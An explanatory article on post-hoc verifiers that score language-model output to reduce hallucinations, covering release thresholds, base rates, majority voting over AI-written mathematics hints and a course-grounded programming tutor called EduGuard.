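# Can Post-Hoc Probabilistic Verifiers Reduce Hallucinations in Education, Healthcare and Decision Support?

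## What a verification layer does and how its effect is measured

A post-hoc probabilistic verifier is a program that estimates how likely a language model's text is to be correct. A rule then uses that estimate to decide what the user gets. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not the content is true, and a fluent falsehood is usually called a hallucination. The verifier does not stop the model from writing hallucinations, because it checks the text only after it is written.

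The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the verifier is a separate model or procedure that scores it. The verifier and the decision rule together make up the verification layer. It helps to distinguish the two because a good verifier can still do harm if the decision rule is badly chosen.

Such checks matter most where the reader cannot easily catch a mistake. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that patients may lack the expertise to judge medical advice, and that a wrong dosage or a missed drug interaction can threaten a life. A pupil who asks a tutoring program for help is in much the same position, because he does not know the answer. Professionals who use decision support (software that recommends an action) may know the field well but lack the time to check every line. A verifier also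 withholds some good answers by mistake. Its value depends on how many errors it removes, how many good answers it withholds, and whether figures from one domain hold in another.

### What counts as a hallucination

Contradicting the document the generator had to work from is a different fault from being false about the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the prompt.

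In older terminology, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something the input neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with a news article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary of the article says the FDA rejected the vaccine, that claim is an intrinsic hallucination. If it mentions a Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not the trial took place.

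The meanings of these words have since changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links the change to the move from narrow tasks such as summarising to open-ended conversation, where there is often no input document to compare with. In *The Map of Misbelief*, "extrinsic" means content not grounded in the model's training data. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, distinguishes both types of hallucination from low factuality and criticises earlier surveys for conflating them. Because "extrinsic" can mean "not in the document" in one paper and "not in the training data" in another, hallucination rates from the two are not comparable.

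The distinction also determines what a check can find. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that comparison with the source can often expose a contradiction, such as a summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the document puts it in Paris. But if the summary adds that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest, which the document doesn't mention, the checker needs outside knowledge. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which concerns a tool for checking an answer's individual facts against a knowledge source, acknowledges that material from outside the prompt can be both true and useful. A verifier that deletes everything missing from the source will therefore delete some true statements, and it will still pass on the source's own mistakes.

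For students and clinicians, it makes sense to define a hallucination broadly, as a fluent statement that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Individual studies use different definitions, so any hallucination rate depends partly on how answers are marked. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content, which could include a true statement with the wrong emphasis. Benchmarks with short answers often count any answer that does not match a reference answer, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that such an answer may be valid but missing from the list of accepted wordings.

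### From draft to decision

Suppose someone asks a health information service about the 2019 Ebola vaccine. The generator drafts three sentences: the FDA approved the vaccine in 2019, people receive it as a single injection, and it protects against every species of Ebola virus. The first two are true, but the third is false because the vaccine protects only against the Zaire species.

The layer can score this draft as a whole or split it into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and score each one. Splitting takes extra computation and can introduce errors, for instance when a claim loses the condition (such as "in adults") that made it true, but it shows which part of the draft is at fault. In this example, the verifier gives the three claims correctness scores of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.20. The threshold is 0.80, and a claim that scores below it is not released unchanged.

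Because the third claim fails, the layer can delete the third sentence and send the other two. It can also return the draft to the generator for a rewrite, perhaps with a passage from a reference work, and score the new version. Or it can withhold the whole answer and either tell the user that no reliable answer is available or pass the question to a nurse. If all three claims had cleared the threshold, the layer would have sent the answer unchanged.

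A whole answer is less likely to be correct than a single claim, because every claim in it must be correct. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%. Published error rates therefore depend on whether they count claims or whole answers. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from late 2025, Aigazine reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. An AI grader with web access counted the errors.

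### Where the score comes from

A verifier can run the same question through the generator several times and measure how much the answers agree, either by counting votes or by computing semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning. It can retrieve passages from a document collection and use an entailment model to classify whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. It can give the question and answer to a second language model to judge. Or it can apply a small detector, trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, to the generator's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text. Kim and colleagues group the medical detectors similarly, into factual verification, checks of a summary's consistency with its source, and uncertainty-based methods.

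Checking agreement among samples is good at exposing arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. If a generator gives the same misconception in all ten samples, an agreement check will give it the highest score. An entailment check avoids this problem but depends on the documents, which may be out of date or may not cover the question.

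Second models are the most flexible source of verification, but also the most uneven. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with oracle verifiers, which are always right. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, is an oracle, but few questions from a ward or a classroom come in a form that Lean can check. Human graders are slow, expensive and noisy. The remaining option is weak verifiers, which are either language models prompted to act as judges or reward models, which developers usually train to predict which of two responses people prefer. Their scores are often poorly calibrated, and they accept many wrong answers. Judges' scores vary with the order of the candidates and favour the judge's own output, while reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. In the experiments,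 individual verifiers' rates of picking out a correct response varied by as much as 37.5 percentage points. A hospital or school therefore learns very little from being told that a second AI checks every answer, unless someone has measured how well that particular AI performs.

Checking also costs money, though that problem, at least, looks solvable. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, systems that generate many candidates and verify them can need 10 to 128 times the computation per question before they beat a plain majority vote. To reduce this, they trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores of their large verifiers. It kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

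### The release rule

Let a correct answer be worth b to the user, let a wrong one cost c, and let silence be worth 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, releasing it brings on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

Releasing beats silence when this is greater than zero, which rearranges to

p > c / (b + c).

The threshold depends on the stakes, not on how good the verifier is. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a right one, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 0.99 if the harm is ninety-nine times the benefit. A tutoring company could defend a threshold of 0.5 for practice hints, but the same threshold would be hard to defend for insulin doses.

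*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes building the same rule into established tests that developers use to compare models, including ones such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches as simply right or wrong. The aim is for models to lose fewer points when they admit uncertainty. The instructions would state a confidence target and a penalty for wrong answers that makes it rational to answer only above that target. If a correct answer earns one point, a target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the rule requires 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) Earlier evaluations mostly left the penalty unstated.

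Withholding an answer rarely has a value of exactly zero. If its value is s, the threshold becomes (c + s) / (b + c). When a nurse picks up the withheld question within a minute, s is positive and the threshold can be higher. The threshold should be lower when the patient gives up and follows a worse source, because s is then negative. The same verifier may therefore need different thresholds for the same questions by day and by night, as the availability of nurses changes.

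All of this requires p to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Suppose c = 4b, so the threshold is 0.8, and a verifier gives a batch of answers a score of 0.9 when only 70% of them are correct. The layer releases the whole batch, and the average result per answer is 0.7b − 0.3 × 4b, a loss of 0.5b. When calibration fails, a designer can still set the threshold from a sample of labelled answers, and conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee.

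C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that recognised printed characters and could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. In 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Machine learning researchers later took up the idea as selective classification, in which a classifier labels only some of its inputs and its error rate is plotted against the share it labels. Chow assumed that the recogniser's probabilities were known, but they are not known for free text, and much of the later work has been on estimating them.

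In an influential paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. The verifier, trained on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, scored all 100, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method did slightly better than one with 175 billion without it.

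A verifier of this type has an easier task than a verification layer. To choose the best of 100 candidates, it only has to rank them, not decide whether the best one is good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who also study selection, measure success by the generation-verification gap, which is how often at least one candidate is correct minus how often the system picks a correct one. A system could close that gap and still send out a wrong answer whenever all the candidates were wrong. Results on selection are encouraging for verification layers, but they do not show that the scores could be used to set a threshold for accepting an answer.

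### One verifier at two base rates

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The base rate (its error rate before any check) is 10%. The verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and the layer withholds every flagged answer. It therefore withholds 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, and releases 830 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

The standard measures are ratios of these counts. Coverage, the share of questions for which the layer releases an answer, is 83%. The released error rate is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%. Recall, the share of real errors that the verifier flags, is 80%. Flag precision, the share of flags that mark real errors, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Over-refusal, which means withholding or redoing a good answer, happens to 90 of the 900 good answers.

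The drop in the error rate from 10% to 2.4% needs to be read alongside coverage, because a layer that released only its ten safest answers might well have no errors and still be useless. Withholding 170 answers at random would leave the error rate at about 10%, so the verifier in the example is identifying wrong answers better than chance.

Now let the generator improve until only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and leave the verifier as it was.

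| | 10% wrong before the check | 1% wrong before the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors stopped | 80 | 8 |
| Errors released | 20 | 2 |
| Good answers withheld | 90 | 99 |
| Coverage | 83% | 89.3% |
| Released error rate | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Flag precision | 47% | 7.5% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The layer now withholds 99 correct answers to stop 8 errors. AUROC, probably the most common single figure in papers on verifiers, does not show this. It is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (a tie counts as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it always compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, it does not depend on how many there are of each.

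Whether the layer is still worth using depends on how large c is relative to b. At the 10% base rate, it prevents 80 errors and withholds 90 correct answers, so it is worth using when c is more than 1.125 times b. At 1%, it prevents 8 errors and withholds 99 correct answers, so c must be more than about 12 times b. The release rule gives the same result. Of the flagged answers, 90 out of 170 (53%) are correct at the 10% base rate, and 99 out of 107 (93%) are correct at 1%. With c = 4b and a threshold of 0.8, the layer should withhold flagged answers at the 10% base rate. At 1% it should release them, which means ignoring the verifier.

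This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to tune a verifier and the data it is later applied to. A verifier tuned at the 10% base rate would give its flagged answers a score of 0.53. At the 1% base rate, it would still rank answers equally well, but the 0.53 would be badly wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' formula for combining several verifiers accounts for the base rate through a separate term for the overall share of correct responses, which they estimate from a labelled sample of 1% of the test set. The formula also assumes that the verifiers err independently, given whether the answer is correct. Verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes would break that assumption and make the combined score overconfident.

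When a person reviews the flagged answers, each false alarm takes time to read. The reviewer reads about two flagged answers per real error at the 10% base rate and about thirteen at 1%. People probably wouldn't keep reading closely at the 1% rate.

The example so far assumes that someone knows which answers are wrong. In practice, people or a program must grade the answers, and sometimes that program is the verifier itself. At the 10% base rate, the verifier would flag 170 of every 1,000 answers as wrong before filtering, while accurate human graders would find 100 errors. After filtering, the verifier would flag none of the remaining 830 answers, because the layer has withheld everything it flagged, but the graders would still find 20 errors. A study that used the same verifier to filter and to grade could therefore honestly report that errors fell from 17% to zero.

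### How often the strongest models are wrong

The effect of a verifier therefore depends heavily on the base rate of errors, which for the best models of late 2026 varies greatly with the questions asked. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual recall in fields that include health, law and software engineering. Its net score rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest score, 67, with 79% of questions correct. Subtracting the score from the percentage correct implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, and so declined or only partly answered about 9%. The questions are deliberately hard, and the October 2026 version dropped those that had become too easy to separate the models, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

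The same benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. A model with that rate that got 60% of the questions right would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of all, but its hallucination rate by this formula is roughly 57%, or 12 out of 21. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that small cannot have reached this rate through broad knowledge, so it must be declining most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

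Models of this kind already have a rule for when to answer and when to abstain, and the developer can change it between versions. In a system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) from September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A verification layer tuned on the older model's answers would therefore receive a different mix of correct and incorrect answers after the upgrade. The errors that remain when a model chooses to answer are probably also the confident ones, which a verifier that relies on the model's uncertainty is least likely to catch.

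Developers' documents are less useful for estimating the absolute rate. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) tested the model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make any error, and less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

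No published figure can replace measuring the base rate of errors in a particular tutoring program or clinic. People have to grade a sample of its answers, and the sample has to be larger when the generator makes fewer errors. At a base rate of 1%, 300 answers contain about three errors, too few to distinguish 1% from 2% with any confidence. Measuring a verifier's recall on 50 real errors at that rate would require grading about 5,000 answers.

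## Majority voting over AI-written mathematics hints

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tried one of the simplest checks on a tutoring program by asking the generator ten times and keeping the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency or majority voting, although the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half. People graded the hints with and without the vote, so the error rates do not depend on the verifier's own assessment. The rates are for the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes on the same problems.

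### The hints and the vote

The problems came from the free OpenStax textbooks through OATutor, an open-source tutoring program. Pardos and Bhandari chose one learning objective from each of four books, pasted every problem into ChatGPT without further instructions, and treated the reply as a hint. The replies were full worked solutions, with a median length of 355 words. A hint passed the quality check if its final answer and working were right and its language was appropriate. Six undergraduates from the OATutor team graded the hints and agreed with one another almost perfectly. They failed the hints for 32% of the problems.

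Every failed hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working. Majority voting compares only final answers, so it could catch these errors, but it would accept a solution that reached the right number by invalid steps.

For the vote, ChatGPT solved each problem ten times. The graders grouped the solutions by final answer, took the largest group, and broke ties at random. A learner would then see a hint from that group. The procedure never withholds a hint, so coverage is 100%. The winning answer's share of the votes, such as seven out of ten, could serve as a correctness score with a threshold, but Pardos and Bhandari used the votes only to choose an answer.

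| Subject | Topic | Problems | Wrong before the vote | Wrong after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary algebra | Solving equations by adding or subtracting | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | Solving linear equations by a general method | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | Finding a linear equation | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | Independent and mutually exclusive events | 24 | 29% | 13% |

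The reductions are large, but the samples are small. Two per cent of 15 problems is less than one problem, which is possible only because the figures are averages across six graders who sometimes disagreed. Thirteen per cent of 24 is about three problems. Across the four subjects, the vote cut wrong hints from about 23 in 74 to fewer than 4. With only 24 problems, even the perfect score in elementary algebra is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

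The choice of topics may also make the results look better than they should. The experiment needed at least eight usable problems per topic, and the plan was to replace any topic that had fewer after the quality check. Intermediate and college algebra each had exactly eight. A topic on which ChatGPT usually failed could therefore have been replaced before its error rate was reported.

### Why a vote removes some mistakes and keeps others

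Suppose ChatGPT solves a certain problem correctly in 40% of attempts. Whether a majority vote picks the right answer depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they split evenly over six different answers, ten attempts give the right answer four votes on average and each wrong answer one. If all the wrong attempts make the same mistake, the right answer gets four votes on average and the wrong answer gets six.

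| How the wrong attempts fall | Right with one attempt | Right after a vote of 10 | Right after a vote of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six different wrong answers, 10% each | 40% | 76% | nearly 100% |
| One wrong answer, 60% | 40% | 27% | about 2% |

More attempts make the outcome more certain in both rows, but in the lower row the vote becomes more certain to pick the wrong answer. Voting tends to pick the right answer when it is the most common single answer, even if the model gives it less than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also explains this, using a model that is right in only 30% of its attempts. In an early success cited in the guide, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

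The intermediate algebra result looks like the upper row. Nearly half of the hints were wrong before the vote, yet the right answer won on almost every problem, so the wrong hints must mostly have given different answers. That is plausible for linear equations, where dropping a minus sign in one attempt and misadding two constants in another will usually give different values of x.

Pardos and Bhandari do not break down the wrong answers, so any explanation of why statistics improved less is partly a guess. The most likely one is that many attempts made the same mistake. People often confuse independent events with mutually exclusive ones, and a model that has picked up this confusion from its training text will probably repeat it in most attempts. The form of a question can also make wrong attempts agree. If it asks whether two events are independent, there are only two possible answers,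 so every wrong attempt gives the same one.

Chance could also explain much of the gap. If three errors fell at random among the 48 problems in elementary algebra and statistics, all three would land in the same subject about 23% of the time. The statistics problems all came from one section of one textbook. The result is a reason to expect voting to do worse on conceptual questions, but it doesn't establish how much worse.

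### What learners gained from the hints

Pardos and Bhandari also ran a randomised experiment with adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants took a three-question test, practised on five problems, and took the same test again. During practice, each participant had hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those without hints were still told whether each answer was right and could ask for the solution.

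| Help during practice | Learners | Average before | Average after | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT hints | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Human tutors' hints | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| No hints | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

The gain with ChatGPT's hints was significantly larger than the gain without hints (p = 0.011). The gain with human hints fell just short of significance against the same control group (p = 0.087), and the two hint groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.416). These results don't show that ChatGPT's hints were better than the tutors'. The ChatGPT group started about ten points lower, which left more room to improve, and it still finished below the group with human hints. In an earlier pilot with 77 people, the human hints had done better.

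The experiment did not test majority voting, because one of the researchers had checked every ChatGPT hint by hand and removed the problems with bad ones. Pardos and Bhandari nevertheless conclude that algebra is ready for "completely autonomous educational content generation". The error rates partly support that claim, at least for the topics tested, but the learning gains do not.

In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, journalist Jill Barshay thought a 13% error rate was too high for students learning mathematics. She also pointed out that 120 of the roughly 400 recruits did not finish the work, even though they were paid adults, and doubted that children who struggle with a subject would stick with it. The later classroom trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, did involve pupils.

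Voting may not be worthwhile for a fixed bank of problems. A person needed about 38 seconds to check a hint, and the whole set took 47 minutes. A publisher can check the hints once and reuse them for years. Voting is more useful when a program writes hints on the spot, for a problem or a half-finished solution that nobody has seen before.

### How much harm a wrong hint does

The release rule needs a value for c, the harm done by a wrong answer, which is hard to estimate in tutoring. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) studied this harm directly in *When LLMs Hallucinate* by giving learners feedback that contained a model's errors. They randomly assigned 252 people to four groups, who worked through twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. One group received accurate feedback, one received feedback with errors in half of it, one received feedback with errors in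 all of it, and a control group received no feedback. The researchers preregistered the design and measured learning by asking the same questions before and after.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong gained significantly more than learners with no feedback, as did learners whose feedback was always right. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result.

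The half-wrong group is closer to what an unfiltered tutoring program would deliver, and the researchers report no significant gain for it. With about 63 people per group, this could be noise. It could also mean that a mix of right and wrong hints is worse than consistently wrong ones, because a learner who has just seen several good explanations has less reason to distrust the next one.

The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the feedback useful. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated it more useful than the other feedback groups did. According to a later one, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The earlier sentence is probably a mistake, because the later one fits the surrounding argument, which contrasts what people learned with what they thought of the feedback. The summary alone is not enough to cite the finding in either direction.

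The results of Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, were much less reassuring. Most of their participants struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even with access to reading materials and the internet, and the errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was only quasi-experimental, but it examined open-ended online learning in science and technology, a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use.

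The two studies are compatible if the harm depends on whether the learner notices the error. In that case, voting is a particular concern, because the errors it leaves are rare among many good hints and tend to be ones that most attempts share, which are probably the plausible ones. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who already knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. The pupils who most need a hint are therefore the least likely to catch a bad one, and a tutoring company should not assume that c is small because the always-wrong group did well.

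### Voting with newer models

Later studies in education mostly concern grading, where the generator produces a mark instead of a hint. Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, had three OpenAI models mark 18,000 solutions to college algebra questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. Other language models had written the solutions, and people had graded them by hand. A majority vote over ten markings of each solution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human grades from 90.64% to 91.93%, GPT-4.1-nano's from 92.26% to 93.07%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 94.42% to 94.47%. For GPT-4.1-mini, this was a net gain of 9 marks that matched the human grades, and it required 162,000 extra calls to the model.

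One question in the set illustrates the lower row of the arithmetic. Human graders accepted 17% of its solutions, while GPT-4o accepted 44% with a single marking and 45% after a vote over ten markings. GPT-4o consistently applied the wrong criterion for a correct answer, so voting did not improve the result.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found the same with newer models at Khan Academy, an online education provider. It compared votes over one, three, five and seven samples on 900 high school students' conversations about mathematics, which three trained people had also scored. Larger votes brought no significant improvement for any of the four models. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself at 0.94 and with the human scorers at 0.70, so most of its errors recurred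 across samples and voting had very little variation to remove.

Frohn's results also suggest that reasoning is a better use of money than repeated calls. Seven GPT-5.4 calls raised the model's agreement with people from 0.701 to 0.714. A single call with "low" reasoning effort, which lets the model work through the case before it answers, reached 0.760 and cost about 23% more than one ordinary call. The two smaller GPT-5.4 models did worse at that setting, so a school would have to test its own model.

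Other kinds of marking show similar stability. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model graded 435 geometry exams four times and reached the same pass or fail decision each time for 94.7% of candidates. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, cautions that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that repeated scoring makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

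Polling different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes, has had mixed results. Frohn cites work by Xue and colleagues in which five different models together scored short answers better than one model voting with itself, but still agreed only modestly with people. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models together matched the official marks in 84.3% of cases, and the best of them alone did so in 84.5%. Voting fell further behind the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model alone on 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

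When models reason before they answer, their wrong answers may match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. On 500 competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the smaller version of the model matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. Across eight models, a majority vote over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for those with reasoning and 3.5 for those without.

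That difference is weaker evidence against voting than it looks, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. On those problems, voting eliminated about a quarter of the remaining errors in both cases, so it still helps somewhat on mathematics with definite answers. On hard science questions, however, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' chance of a right answer on most of the problems tested.

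A tutoring program might use the vote share, or semantic entropy for free-text answers, as a correctness score for withholding doubtful hints. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Agreement among 50 samples carried some information about correctness for every model tested, but not much. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The score would surely do better on school algebra, which is much easier. But on questions like GPQA's, a program that released answers with at least 80% agreement, expecting at least 80% of them to be correct, would be wrong nearly half the time.

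## Checking a programming tutor's claims against course material

Majority voting compares final answers, but much of what a programming tutor writes has no final answer. Ten explanations of why a loop never ends can all be right without sharing a sentence. A program called a verifier can instead check each statement against the course notes. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for beginners that uses one. In the paper's tests, the tutor made about half as many unsupported claims with the verifier as without it, but the number of wrong replies fell by much less.

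### From question to released reply

When a student asks something, EduGuard classifies the question, retrieves five passages from material the instructor has approved, and chooses a type of reply, such as an explanation, a hint or a refusal to write the assignment. The generator, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, drafts the reply. The verification layer then works as follows:

1. It splits the draft into claims.
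2. For each claim, it searches the course material again and takes the three best-matching passages.
3. An entailment model called DeBERTa estimates the probability that each passage supports the claim. The claim counts as supported if at least one passage reaches 0.65.
4. If more than 20% of the claims are unsupported, the generator writes a second draft using the verifier's feedback.
5. If the second draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance. A student who asks which question will be on the quiz, for example, gets a list of things to practise.

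A separate check also triggers a new draft when the reply gives away a solution that the student is supposed to work out.

The 20% limit applies to the reply as a whole, and the layer does not delete individual claims. A reply with ten claims can therefore go out with two unsupported ones, while a reply with four claims needs support for all of them, because one in four is 25%. Failed claims also count equally, so a wrong diagnosis of the student's bug has the same weight as an unsupported aside.

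### Results with and without the verifier

Two instructors and three teaching assistants wrote 600 test questions about concepts, bugs, misconceptions and assignments. Some mixed Bangla and English, and some were attempts to get a full solution from the tutor. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims that the tutor presents as fact but the course material does not support.

| System | Hallucination | Correct replies |
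| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama with a tutoring prompt, no course material | 16.8% | 82.5% |
| Llama with course material and assignment rules | 7.9% | 87.4% |
| EduGuard without the verifier | 10.0% | 86.8% |
| EduGuard with the generator checking itself | 7.7% | 87.4% |
| EduGuard | 4.9% | 90.1% |

The entailment model removed 5.1 percentage points, about twice the 2.3 removed by the generator's check of its own work. This fits the usual worry that a model tends to miss the mistakes it has just made.

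However, using the 10.0% rate as the baseline may overstate the verifier's contribution. The simpler system in the second row also has no verifier, and its rate was 7.9%. Against that baseline, the improvement is 3.0 percentage points instead of 5.1. Chance could explain the difference between the two baselines, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap, but that uncertainty also weakens the claim that the verifier halves hallucinations.

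Hossain and colleagues also tested EduGuard on 150 questions posted on public forums about CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course. Its hallucination rate rose to 6.8%, and 86.7% of its replies were correct. Forum posts often leave out part of the code or refer to course files that the system does not have. A system in which the generator checked itself had a hallucination rate of 9.2% on the same questions, but with so few questions the intervals overlap heavily (3.8% to 10.8% for EduGuard and 5.4% to 13.8% for the self-check).

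### The cost of a stricter limit

Hossain and colleagues ran the benchmark with five different limits on the share of unsupported claims.

| Unsupported claims allowed | Hallucination | Over-refusal | Correct replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Each step towards a stricter limit lowers hallucination by less and raises over-refusal by more than the step before. Going from 30% to 25% lowers hallucination by 1.2 points and raises over-refusal by 1.7. Going from 15% to 10% lowers hallucination by only 0.5 points and raises over-refusal by 4.8. The drafts that fail only at the strictest setting have perhaps one doubtful claim in eight, and that claim may well be true but missing from the notes.

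Correctness peaks at a middle setting because a loose limit lets through more replies with false claims and a strict limit discards more good drafts. A discarded draft may be replaced by a worse one or by a refusal that does not answer the question. The best and worst settings differ by only 2.2 points, or about 13 replies in 600, and the confidence intervals overlap. Hossain and colleagues also do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing the limit, so 20% may have scored highest partly by chance on this benchmark.

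Correctness is also a questionable basis for choosing the limit. If the raters marked refusals as incorrect, as the drop in correctness at the strict end suggests, a refusal and a false explanation count as equally bad. A tutoring company that thinks a false explanation does more harm should choose a limit below 20%. It would first want to know how many of the over-refusals were only redrafts, which delay the student by a few seconds, and how many left the student without an answer. The published table combines the two, so it does not give the system's coverage.

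### Supported claims and true claims

The hallucination measure is very close to what the verifier filters on, so the layer will reduce measured hallucinations almost by definition, even if the replies become no more accurate.

It is also unclear who or what counted the supported and unsupported claims. Three teaching assistants rated the replies without knowing which system had written them. Hossain and colleagues report how well the assistants agreed on correctness and on three aspects of teaching quality, but not on hallucination. Under the published formulas, the shares of supported and unsupported claims should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94.3% for EduGuard (89.4% and 4.9%) and only 73.6% for a rival tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. More than a quarter of the rival tutor's claims must have been counted as neither supported nor unsupported, by a rule the paper does not give.

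The correctness ratings are better evidence because people made them. The verifier raised the share of correct replies from 86.8% to 90.1%. Incorrect replies therefore fell by a quarter, from 13.2% to 9.9%, or about 20 fewer in 600, while the hallucination rate fell by half. A school should expect an improvement closer to the one-quarter reduction.

The benefit might be even smaller with a better generator. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so it makes plenty of errors for a verifier to find. A current large model given the same course notes would probably make fewer.

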